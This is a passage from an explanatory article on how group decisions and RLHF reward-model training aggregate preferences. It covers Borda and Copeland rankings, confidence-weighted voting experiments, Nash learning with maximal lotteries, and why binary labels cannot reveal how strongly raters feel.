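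The researchers tested six simple rules. Each scores every destination and predicts that the group will choose the one with the highest score. The rules were averaging, Copeland, counting first choices (plurality), multiplying the members' scores, counting how often a destination was in a member's top three, and "least misery", which scores a destination by its lowest individual rating.

These rules can disagree, as in the paper's worked example with four members and ten destinations. Destination 2 receives scores of 9, 6, 10 and 8 from the four members, and destination 9 receives 10, 9, 2 and 10. No other destination wins under any of the rules below.

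| Rule | Destination 2 | Destination 9 | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average of scores | 33 | 31 | 2 |
| Sum of squared scores | 281 | 285 | 9 |
| Product of scores | 4,320 | 1,800 | 2 |
| Least misery (lowest score) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| First choices | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Three members love destination 9 and the fourth does not, while destination 2 suits all four fairly well. Destination 9 wins a head-to-head vote three to one.

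Emamgholizadeh and colleagues compared these fixed rules with predictors that learn from other groups. The idea comes from social decision scheme theory, which psychologists developed to describe how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. A decision scheme is a table in which each row is one way the members' first choices can be divided, and the entries give the probability that such a group ends up with each option. Under the theory, researchers estimate the table from observed groups instead of assuming a rule such as "the majority wins". But four people choosing among ten destinations can divide their first choices in 715 ways, far too many rows to estimate from 79 groups.

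The researchers therefore replaced the table with a standard statistical classifier, which takes the ten group scores from one of the simple rules and estimates which destination the group will choose. They trained it on about three quarters of the groups, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits of the data. They measured accuracy, the share of groups whose exact choice the method predicted. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

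The classifier did better than the corresponding simple rule in all six cases. Its best basic version used averaged scores and was right almost 50% of the time. Plain averaging was the best of the simple rules. The researchers also asked ten students and colleagues to predict the choices from the members' scores. These people were right 37% of the time on average, and the best of them was right 46% of the time, a little below plain averaging.

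If the classifier and plain averaging were both right for between 46% and 50% of groups, learning from other groups gained at most about three correct predictions out of 79. Emamgholizadeh and colleagues describe the learned predictions as significantly more accurate than those of the standard rules, but they list significant improvements only over least misery and first choices (p = 0.048 and 0.049). The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the ten participants judged all 79 groups in about 20 minutes, or some 15 seconds per group, and did not know that the options were travel destinations.

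Another result suggests that the pattern of scores matters more than the particular destinations. The basic classifier predicted the four most popular destinations too often. The researchers added 1,200 artificial groups to the training data by shuffling the destination labels in real groups and moving the scores and the choice to match. This makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by learning which destinations are popular. Accuracy with averaged scores rose significantly (p = 0.019), and this version was the best predictor in the study.

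Learning also helped when scores were missing. The researchers deleted scores at random, each with a probability of up to 60%. Accuracy fell for both methods, but faster for plain averaging.

The success of averaging doesn't show that groups respond to intensity, because most of the scores came from ranks. In 55 of the 79 groups, participants had ranked the destinations, and the researchers turned the ranks into scores by giving 10 to the first choice, 9 to the second and so on. An average of such scores is a Borda count. The other 24 groups had rated the destinations on a ten-point scale. The researchers then squared all the scores to exaggerate the difference between destinations that people liked a lot and those they liked less. For the ranked groups, squaring made the step from second place to first worth 19 points and the step from last place to ninth worth 3, regardless of how strongly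 the participant felt about either step. Emamgholizadeh and colleagues report that Borda performed very similarly to averaging, as one would expect when most of the scores come from ranks.

*Observing User Behavior in Group Recommender Systems* analyses 200 students in 60 groups, probably from an overlapping set of participants. Each student rated 11 European capitals on a five-point scale, and groups of two to four then agreed on their top two. The paper compares three rules for predicting group preferences: averaging, least misery and "most pleasure", which scores an option by its highest individual rating. Least misery had the lowest typical prediction error, at 0.92 points against 1.04 for averaging and 1.77 for most pleasure. In the worst-predicted group, however, averaging had the smallest error, at 1.81 against 2.17 for least misery. On two measures of how well the rules predicted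 the group's ranking, all three performed almost equally well. The paper concludes that different groups follow different rules.

### Median members and persuasion

When a group chooses a number, such as an amount of money, rather than one of ten destinations, researchers can measure how much each member shifts the result. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2015), in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, studied two such decisions. In one, a group received a gift from another party and decided how much to give back. In the other, the group made a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery.

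Each member of a five-person group first stated privately what the group should choose. The group then discussed the choice in a private room, with no experimenter present and no set voting rule. Afterward, a random draw determined whether the group's decision or one member's private answer took effect for everyone, so members had a reason to give honest private answers.

Ambrus and colleagues arranged the five private answers in each group from lowest to highest and estimated how much weight each position had:

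$$G = a + b_1 d_{(1)} + b_2 d_{(2)} + b_3 d_{(3)} + b_4 d_{(4)} + b_5 d_{(5)}$$

Here $G$ is the group's decision, $d_{(1)}$ is the lowest private answer and $d_{(3)}$ is the median. If groups averaged their members' answers, every weight $b$ would be one fifth. If they chose the median answer, $b_3$ would be 1 and the other weights 0.

In a made-up example, five group members want to give back 1, 2, 3, 6 and 13. The average is 5 and the median is 3. If each member prefers amounts closer to her own answer, majority voting leads to the median, because the median beats any other amount in a head-to-head vote. Maximizing the sum of utilities leads to the average if each member's loss grows with the square of the distance from her answer, because the member who wants 13 then loses far more from a choice of 3 than the others do from a choice of 5. Comparing the median with the average is therefore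 similar to comparing majority rule with summed intensity, but not equivalent, because the participants stated only their preferred amounts and not how much they would mind a different one.

Neither simple hypothesis fit the data. The median member had a significant influence in both tasks. In the gift task, so did the members just above and just below the median, while the two extremes had no significant effect. In the lottery task, the second least cautious member and the most cautious one also had a significant influence. Ambrus and colleagues suggest that arguments for avoiding risk may be especially persuasive. If the group in the invented case gave equal weight to its three middle members and none to the extremes, it would choose about 3.7, between the median and the average.

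The results also showed no clear sign of polarization. The intercept $a$ was not significantly different from zero, and the weights were consistent with a sum of 1, whereas polarization of the kind described above would make the sum larger. On average, groups gave back less and took fewer risks than individuals. Ambrus and colleagues attribute both shifts mainly to skewed opinions, although they can look like the effect of discussion pushing everyone in one direction. In the invented case, a group that settles on the median of 3 gives back 2 less than its members wanted on average, even if nobody has changed her mind. An intercept estimated without accounting for the median could reflect the same effect. Polarization may still occur in other settings, such as political discussions, where some studies have found that talking makes views more extreme.

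Each person took part in several groups, so the researchers could also test whether influence depends on the person or on her position in the group. Position was better than identity at explaining how far a member's private answer lay from her group's decision, and adding identity to position improved the explanation only modestly. Member weights fitted to one group may therefore predict another group's decision poorly, because someone who got a high weight may have been near the middle of the first group but be at an extreme in the second.

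After a group decision, members also tended to move their next private answers towards it, and those with extreme views moved most. A formula that uses only members' answers from before the discussion can still predict the outcome, but it can't distinguish members who were persuaded from those who went along without being persuaded.

A formula of this kind can fail altogether if an option changes how the members affect one another. *Group choices seemingly at odds with individual preferences* (Laurent Salazar, Nicolis and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest demonstration, using cockroaches that could choose between two shelters, one of which smelled of vanillin. Fourteen males tested alone entered the scented shelter more often and stayed longer. But in 13 groups of 16 insects, an average of 5.7 settled in the unscented shelter and 2.8 in the scented one. The researchers suggest, with support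 from a simulation, that vanillin attracts each insect but weakens the attraction between them, so the group gathers where the smell is absent. This is not evidence about how people choose, but it shows that a group may not choose the option every member prefers when members respond to each other as well as to the options.

### Tasks with a correct answer

Some experiments do record how strongly each member holds an opinion, but they measure confidence on a task that has a right answer. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) tested 21 students in seven groups of three. On each of 12 trials, every student watched a different rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks. All three sequences came from the same imaginary coin, either fair or biased to produce 60% red. Each student guessed which coin it was and stated a confidence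 between 50% and 100%. The three then discussed the evidence and gave a joint answer.

A plain majority vote counts the three guesses equally. Confidence-weighted voting gives each guess a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

$$w_i = \ln\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the member's confidence. Suppose one student is 76% confident that the coin is biased and the other two are each 51% confident that it is fair. The weights are 1.15 for "biased" and 0.04 twice for "fair", so "biased" wins although two of the three voted against it. If the members' evidence is independent and their confidence is accurate, this is the best possible way to combine their votes. The weights are logarithms because the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum.

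Real groups and the confidence-weighted vote were each right on 76.2% of trials, compared with 66.7% for the plain majority, a difference of eight out of 84 group decisions. The size of this difference depends on the design, because Meyen and colleagues built half of the trials so that one confident member ought to outweigh two unsure ones. The groups' stated confidence is better evidence that they matched the formula than equal accuracy, which they could have reached with different answers. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.83 with the confidence that the formula predicted.

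On average, the groups gave confidence less weight than the formula does. Meyen and colleagues raised each weight to a power $\beta$, which is 1 if a group uses the full weights and 0 if it counts all votes equally. The average estimate was 0.67, which reduces the confident student's weight in the example above from about 29 times that of each unsure student to between nine and ten times. With only seven groups, though, one of the two statistical comparisons showed no clear advantage for the reduced weights over the full ones.

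A harder task gave a different result. *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation* (Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki, 2020) reports an experiment in which 119 Japanese undergraduates imagined that they had crash-landed on the moon and ranked 15 salvaged items by their value for survival. The students first ranked the items alone and rated their confidence in each rank on a five-point scale. They then ranked the items again in 25 groups of four or five, with instructions to agree on every item and not to use majority voting.

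The researchers compared the groups with a standard Borda count of the members' own rankings and with a confidence-weighted Borda count. In the weighted version, a member's share of the vote on an item is

$$W_i = \frac{e^{k c_i}}{\sum_j e^{k c_j}}$$

where $c_i$ is now her confidence from 1 to 5 and $k$ sets how much confidence counts. At $k = 0$ everyone has an equal share. At $k = 1$, the setting for the main comparison, three members with confidences of 1, 3 and 5 have shares of about 2%, 12% and 87%.

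Experts at NASA had supplied a correct ranking. The error score adds up the distances between each item's rank and its correct rank, up to a maximum of 112. Average error was 36.88 for groups, 39.96 for standard Borda, 41.12 for confidence-weighted Borda and 46.99 for individuals. All three ways of combining opinions beat individuals, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Weighting by confidence did slightly worse than standard Borda.

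Hamada and colleagues also looked for the value of $k$ that best matched each group. For 64% of the groups it was zero, which is unweighted Borda, and they take this as a sign that more than half of the groups made no use of confidence. Their method weakens this inference because they matched the formula's error score to the group's, and two very different rankings can be equally far from the correct one. Unweighted Borda often came closest to a group's accuracy, but it may not have come closest to the ranking the group chose.

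Confidence was more informative in the coin task than in the moon task. In the coin task, the students' stated confidence correlated with the confidence that the evidence justified at 0.73 on average. In the moon task, confidence had no reliable overall relation to error once the researchers let that relation vary between items. Moderate weighting by confidence began to help when Hamada and colleagues simulated larger groups of up to 50 from the same students' answers.

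Neither experiment tests preference intensity. The students on the imaginary moon all wanted to survive, so a confident member deserved more weight only if she was more likely to be right about how. The screen-reader users in the savings example have a claim to more weight because more is at stake for them. The logarithmic formula can't account for those stakes because it takes probabilities as inputs, and a utility of 10 isn't a probability.

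None of these experiments had groups judge AI responses, and none compared how well reported intensities and ranks predict choices where the two disagree. A direct test would have raters state how much they value several responses, then discuss them and choose one. Most of the useful cases would resemble the savings example, where equal-weight utilities favour C but both Borda and majority voting favour B. The researchers would have to fix any weights on members in advance or estimate them from the same group's other decisions. They would also need to score each rule on how well it predicts the group's choice, whereas reward model accuracy usually means how often the model predicts individual preference labels.

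## Which voting rule does standard reward-model training follow?

The way developers fit a reward model determines which voting rule it follows, though they rarely choose that rule deliberately. If they pool all the raters' labels and fit a single Bradley–Terry model, the model ranks responses by Borda count under idealized conditions. If they first reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote, the same procedure gives the Copeland ranking. Neither ranking depends on how strongly raters prefer one response to another.

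Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the Borda result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this result to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Several others later rediscovered the equation.

### Why pooled labels give the Borda ranking

Take one prompt with a finite list of responses. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ be the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the developer has unlimited labels, spread evenly over all pairs. Fitting the model means choosing the scores $r$ that minimize the loss

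$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\,\log \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

If only the score of $a$ rises slightly, the two loss terms that compare $a$ with $b$ change at a combined rate of $\sigma(r_a - r_b) - p(a,b)$, which is the predicted share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the actual share.

Second, these differences must add up to zero for each response at the minimum, since otherwise a small change in its score would reduce the loss. So for every $a$,

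$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the sum of the win rates the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the sum of $a$'s actual win rates. The right side multiplied by the number of raters is the Borda score of $a$. The model can be wrong about every pair as long as each response's total is right.

Third, the totals fix the order of the scores. Add ½ to both sides, which counts a comparison of $a$ with itself as a tie. The left side becomes $f(r_a)$, where

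$$f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r_c)$$

and the sum now runs over all the responses. This function is the same for every response and always rises with $t$. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In the savings example, A and C have 8 Borda points each and B has 11. A and C must therefore have equal scores, which we can set to zero. Four of the nine raters prefer A to B and four prefer A to C, so A's actual win rates add up to 8/9. Its predicted win rates are ½ against C and $\sigma(-r_B)$ against B. Setting ½ + $\sigma(-r_B)$ equal to 8/9 gives $r_B = \ln(11/7)$, or about 0.45.

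| Comparison | Raters who agree | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 5 of 9 (56%) | 61% |
| B over C | 6 of 9 (67%) | 61% |
| C over A | 5 of 9 (56%) | 50% |

The model gives A and C the same score, even though C beats A by five to four and has a total utility of 48 to A's 20. If the developer then trains a language model with $\tau = 1$, B's probability rises by a factor of 11/7 relative to A and C. With $\tau = 0.1$, the factor is about 92. DPO minimizes the same kind of loss, so in this idealized setting it favours B in the same way.

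### What the proof assumes

The proof requires unlimited data, a separate adjustable score for each response, evenly sampled pairs, and a loss with a minimum at finite scores. The last condition fails if every rater prefers one response to all the others, because the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle this case by adding a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r_a^2$, that keeps scores finite. The penalty adds $\lambda t$ to $f(t)$, and the sum still rises with $t$, so the ranking is still Borda's.

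They also checked the result in a simulation where the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 has a utility equal to its number for everyone. An option $a$ at or above 0.8 has a utility of $2a$ half the time and 0 otherwise, as if only half the raters valued it. The option 0.9 therefore has an average utility of 0.9, more than any option below 0.8. But it wins only about half of its comparisons, so it has the same Borda score as the option 0.4. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average utilities.

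Unequal sampling changes the Borda score. Halpern and colleagues define the score as the probability that a random rater prefers a response to one drawn at random from the pool of sampled responses. Comparisons against responses that the language model produces often therefore count for more, and the developer can change which response wins by changing the pool.

### How a third response can reverse a majority's choice

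Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate this with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. Three rank blue first, red second and green last. If red and blue are the only options, blue wins three to two. If green is added, red wins with 7 Borda points, while blue has 6 and green has 2.

Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Including green raises red's score relative to blue's because all five people prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green. Solving the matching equations puts red about 0.31 above blue, so the fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

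The researchers tested the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons. They trained a reward model on these, then trained the language model to maximize its score, with no penalty for diverging from the original model. The language model almost always answered blue with two colours and red with three. This setup is far simpler than real training, which involves many prompts and long responses, but it shows that the reversal can occur in a trained neural network as well as in the exact formulas.

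Red wins only if green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Suppose raters don't care about wording, and the developer samples three differently worded responses that name red, three that name blue and one that names green. Green then makes up one seventh of the pool, so blue wins.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and coauthors, who weight each sampled response by the share of possible responses that are closer to it than to any other sampled response. Near-duplicates then split a weight instead of each counting in full. This makes the scores more stable when someone adds rewordings, provided raters' preferences change only gradually with the wording. The developer still has to choose how to measure the distance between two responses.

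Red may be the right answer, since everyone ranks it first or second, whereas two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority, and they mention the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. Red would also have the higher total utility if the three blue supporters barely prefer blue to red and the other two detest blue, but the labels do not show how strong these preferences are.

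Borda can also miss both the majority's choice and the response with the highest average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value response $a$ at 10, $b$ at 3 and $c$ at 2. Another 30% value $a$ at 0, $b$ at 3 and $c$ at 2, and the last 10% value them at 0, 1 and 2. Response $a$ has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$), and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But $b$ wins the Borda count because 90% of people prefer it to $c$.

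Raters can change the winner by misreporting how they rank a third option. Suppose the two red supporters in the colour example prefer blue to green. If they label honestly, blue beats red by 8 points to 7. If they claim to prefer green to blue, blue falls to 6 points and red wins. The blue supporters could respond by claiming to prefer green to red, which would lower red to 4 points and make blue the winner again.

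### When the reward model cannot set each score freely

When each response's score can be set independently, the Borda ranking at least respects unanimity, meaning that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee can fail when a reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters.

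They study linear reward models, which compute a response's score as a weighted sum of fixed features. One way to build such a model is to take a pretrained language model, freeze it and train only a new final layer. Each rater's ranking in their setup also follows from some set of weights, so no individual's preferences are too complex for the model. They ask whether training satisfies two conditions:

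- Pareto optimality, another name for unanimity: if every rater prefers one response to another, the model ranks it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the head-to-head majority votes form a consistent ranking, and the model can produce that ranking, it does so.

Training can violate both conditions under the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses, so switching to another loss in that family does not solve the problem.

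In an invented example of how this happens, ten raters compare four reports, and the reward model can use only their page and reference counts. Six raters always prefer the longer report and four always prefer the shorter one. If two reports are equally long, all ten prefer the one with more references.

| Report | Pages | References | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, with a reference | 1 | 1 | −0.005 |
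| Medium | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Long | 4 | 20 | 0.51 |

The fitted weights are about 0.20 for each extra page and −0.005 for each reference. The model therefore scores the short report without a reference slightly higher than the short report with one, although all ten raters prefer the report with the reference.

This happens because 60% of raters prefer the longer report whether it has one extra page or three. A weight on pages alone predicts a majority that is too small for the one-page gap and too large for the three-page gap. A negative weight on references reduces this error, since the longest report has by far the most references. The unanimous comparison pushes the weight the other way, but only weakly, because those two reports differ by a single reference. Yet weights of 1 per page and 0.01 per reference would have matched the majority's preference on every pair.

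Halpern and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original result, say that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they treat respecting it as a minimum standard that every common voting rule meets. They also call the linear model a convenient special case, because developers often train the features along with the final layer. However, they cite later work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to richer models.

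Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the remaining responses that some set of weights could place next, given the ranking so far, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It never places a response above one that everyone prefers to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that checking whether such weights exist is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, and that the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of responses.

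The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies majority consistency, which means that a response most raters rank first comes first, and winner monotonicity, which means that a winner still wins if some raters move it up. It would rank the long report first, followed by the medium one, the short one with a reference, and the short one. However, applying the rule requires knowing how the majority votes on every pair, and in real datasets few raters see any given response.

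*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with a set of linear constraints on the weights. One version deletes some majority preferences to break cycles. Every solution to that version satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency and pairwise majority consistency, and ranks a Condorcet winner first. The guarantee applies only when the constraints have a solution.

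### Taking a majority vote before fitting

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend binary labels in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They propose merging the labels on each pair by majority vote before fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Each $p(a,b)$ in the loss then becomes 1 if most raters prefer $a$ and 0 if most prefer $b$.

The Borda proof also works with these new values. When the training loss is at its minimum, a response's predicted win rates add up to the number of majority votes it wins, which is its Copeland score. So in the savings example, the model ranks the responses B, C, A and no longer ties A with C. In the colour example, blue wins both of its votes and comes first, whether or not green is included.

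Xiao and colleagues show that this method satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency and pairwise majority consistency, and that it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. They assume that every rater has a complete and consistent ranking of the responses and that each response's score can be set independently of the others. The second assumption matters because, as they note, in the linear setting of Ge and colleagues majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency but not the other properties.

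A response that wins every majority vote has no finite best score, but a penalty like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues use keeps the score finite without changing the ranking. Because a five-to-four vote and a nine-to-none vote produce the same label, the sizes of the gaps between scores then depend on the penalty and the length of training.

Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice usually only one person labels each pair, because a second label would double the cost. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, so ordinary training is the same as training on majority labels. They prove that if the recorded labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model will reproduce it, and if one response beats all the others in those labels, the reward model will put it first. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite the failures other researchers had found.

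The theorem is weaker evidence when each pair has only one label, because the "majority" is then a single person. Suppose a different, randomly chosen rater labels each pair in the savings example. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 5/9 × 6/9, or 37%. A wins both of its comparisons 20% of the time, and C does so 19% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score. The reward model matches the recorded labels, but in most cases those labels don't identify B, the group's Condorcet winner.

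Xiao and colleagues also prove that training on one label per pair can violate Pareto optimality and majority consistency, and they call the method's good properties largely incidental. If one rater ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT project, the labels are consistent but represent only that person's preferences. Even then, when different people label nearly identical prompts, the reward model combines their labels, which moves its ranking back towards the Borda ranking.

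The number of raters behind each majority vote matters for the same reason. Suppose new panels of three, drawn from a large population with the same preferences as the five people in the colour example, keep labelling the same pairs. The panels prefer blue to red 65% of the time, blue to green 65% of the time, and red to green every time. Red's win rates add up to 1.35 and blue's to 1.30, so red still comes first. With panels of five, the totals are 1.32 for red and 1.37 for blue, so blue comes first. A few raters per pair can therefore give a ranking between Borda and Copeland. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more raters and much more data.

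Majority labels also discard the size of the majority. Elsewhere in the same paper, Xiao and colleagues propose that if three of five raters prefer one response to another, a language model should produce the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Pooled labels preserve these shares when one Bradley–Terry model fits all the preferences exactly, whereas majority labels replace 60% with 100%.

For groups whose preferences no single Bradley–Terry model can fit, the paper suggests a target based on subgroups. The simplest estimate of that target is the share of raters who rank each response first, which would be 4/9 for A, 2/9 for B and 3/9 for C in the savings example. These are plurality vote shares, used as probabilities instead of to pick one winner. Like the plurality winner, they can't be computed from pairwise shares alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give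 points for each rank, only Borda and its rescaled versions can be.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Any method that gives each response one score must produce a consistent ranking, even when majority preferences form a cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* by training a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first.

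Training then becomes a game between two language models. Both respond to the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. Since the rules are the same for both models, there is an equilibrium in which they follow the same strategy, and people prefer that strategy's responses to those of any other strategy at least half the time.

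For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, this strategy is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that the mathematician Germain Kreweras introduced in the 1960s. Let $M(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the share who prefer $b$ to $a$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $\pi$ such that, for every other set $\pi'$,

$$\sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\,M(a,b)\,\pi'(b) \geq 0$$

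A maximal lottery gives all the probability to the Condorcet winner if there is one. In a cycle, it splits the probability among the responses. Suppose four of nine raters rank three responses ABC, three rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. The lottery ties with A, for example, because B loses to A by 3 votes, C beats A by 1, and (1/9) × 3 equals (3/9) × 1. The lottery picks C more often than B even though seven raters prefer B to C, because its probabilities depend on the whole cycle and not on each response's popularity.

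Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning produces the maximal lottery if raters who are indifferent between two responses choose at random. They tested this on the colour example using Self-Play Preference Optimization, a training method that samples several responses from the language model and rewards each for its average win rate against the others.

This reward resembles a Borda score, but its pool is the model's own current responses, which change during training. Red starts with the highest reward if the three colours are equally common. As the model produces green less often, red's advantage shrinks, and once green falls below a fifth of the responses, blue earns more than red. In the experiment, the model ended up answering blue almost every time, with or without green as an option. When the preferences among three colours formed a cycle, it chose each colour about a third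 of the time, whereas the model trained with RLHF always gave one arbitrary colour.

The comparison was not quite even, because the self-play model received the exact preference shares from the dataset, while the RLHF model depended on a learned reward model. For real text, Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues, in which preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did. The language model trained with Nash learning also beat the RLHF baseline, but the judge was another AI model that compared pairs of summaries. This test favours Nash learning, which trains a model to win such comparisons.

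Developers who use Nash learning usually penalize drift from the starting model, as in RLHF. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty guarantees a single equilibrium. The equilibrium lies between the maximal lottery and the starting model's response distribution, so even a Condorcet winner no longer gets all the probability.

Maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem by allowing a random choice. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that, under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of independence and unanimity while treating everyone equally. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change how the lottery treats the other responses, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy can, no matter how similar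 it is.

Random choice protects a minority only when there is no Condorcet winner. Without a penalty for drift, Nash learning always gives response A in the antidepressant example, because seven of ten raters prefer it, and always gives B in the savings example. This is true no matter how much the three raters who oppose A fear the schedule, or how little use B is to people with screen readers. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning still has a better worst-case guarantee for total welfare than standard RLHF.

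## Can binary labels reveal how strongly raters feel?

Standard reward-model training and Nash learning both use the share of raters who prefer each response, and both can miss the response with the highest total utility. Whether a better method could find it from the same labels depends on how raters make mistakes. If raters always pick the response they value more, binary labels contain no information about intensity. If they sometimes pick the one they value less, and do so more often when they care less, the labels contain some information about intensity, but pooling labels from different raters degrades it.

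### Raters who never err

Take the nine raters from the savings example, keep their rankings, and change their utilities:

| Number of raters | Ranking | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | C, B, A | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The totals are now 40 for A, 71 for B and 20 for C, so B wins, whereas C won with the original utilities. A would win if the first group valued A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other two groups valued their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0. The totals would then be 40 for A, 11 for B and 8 for C. Each rater would give the same binary labels in all three cases.

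Collecting more labels or recording who gave them can't help here, because even a dataset with every rater's name and complete ranking would be identical in all three cases. Any method that picks a winner from that dataset either uses a criterion other than total utility or relies on an assumption about the sizes of the utility gaps, as the Borda count does.

### Inconsistency as a measure of intensity

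The usual reply is that people aren't perfectly consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks A 73% of the time if she values it one unit more than B, and 95% of the time if she values it three units more. If $p$ is the share of occasions on which she picks A, we can turn the formula around to find the gap:

$$u(A) - u(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A single rater's binary labels would reveal how strongly she feels if she judged the same pair often enough and the preference model described her correctly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that mathematical psychologists developed such models to describe individuals. Standard training, however, applies the formula to a whole population.

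Noise makes the two versions of the savings example distinguishable. If one unit of utility equals one unit in the formula, about 54% of pooled labels rank B above C with the original utilities, and about 76% do with the new ones. But in the original version, a small majority of labels still ranks B above C even though C has the higher total utility.

### What pooling does to the signal

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which three raters compare a long summary with a medium-length one. One rater strongly prefers the long summary, and the other two slightly prefer the medium-length one.

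| Rater | Utility of long minus medium | Chance of choosing long |
|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | 95.3% |
| Second | −1 | 26.9% |
| Third | −1 | 26.9% |
| Average | +0.33 | 49.7% |

The long summary has the higher average utility, but slightly more than half of the pooled labels favour the medium one. A reward model fitted to these labels would score the long summary 0.01 below the medium one instead of 0.33 above it.

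This happens because the logistic curve flattens out as the gap grows. A gap of 3 moves the first rater's probability 45 points above one half, while a gap of −1 moves each of the others 23 points below it. Her preference is three times as strong as theirs but has only about twice the effect on the labels. If three raters opposed her, each with a gap of −1, the pooled share for the long summary could never exceed 45.2%, however strongly she felt.

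For small gaps the curve is almost straight, so pooling works better. With gaps of +0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, the pooled share is 50.8%, which correctly favors the option with the higher total utility. Halpern and colleagues state that, in general, pooled shares identify total welfare reliably only if the function that turns gaps into probabilities is linear. As raters make fewer errors, pooled labels therefore come closer to counting votes and further from adding up utilities.

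If each label comes from an anonymous, randomly chosen rater, no number of binary labels can reveal the three raters' true average. In a second group where everyone has the same gap of −0.0127 (about −0.01), 49.7% of labels would also favour the long summary. The labels therefore can't distinguish the two groups, although the long summary is better on average for the three raters and worse for the second group.

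Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels, as long as a rater's choice probability varies continuously with the utility gap between the options. In one proof, they take any group, multiply everyone's utilities by 100, and add indifferent people until the original members make up one hundredth of the total. The averages stay the same, but nearly all the labels are coin flips. A larger multiplier, with more indifferent people to match, can make the labels as uninformative as we like, so no fixed number of labels is enough for every group with those averages.

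### DPO and the Borda count

Direct preference optimization has the same limitation. We can read the score that DPO implies for each response from the trained language model:

$$\hat r(y) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The score is high if training made the response much more probable than it was in the starting model. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, these scores rank responses by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved for reward models. The Borda winner is therefore the response whose probability DPO raises by the largest factor. It may still not be the most probable response after training, because it may have been very rare in the starting model.

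The full summary example also includes a short summary, which the second rater likes as much as the first likes the long one. The average utilities are 1.33 for short, 1 for medium and 1.33 for long. If the developer samples all three equally often, medium wins the Borda count and DPO favours it, although nobody feels strongly about it.

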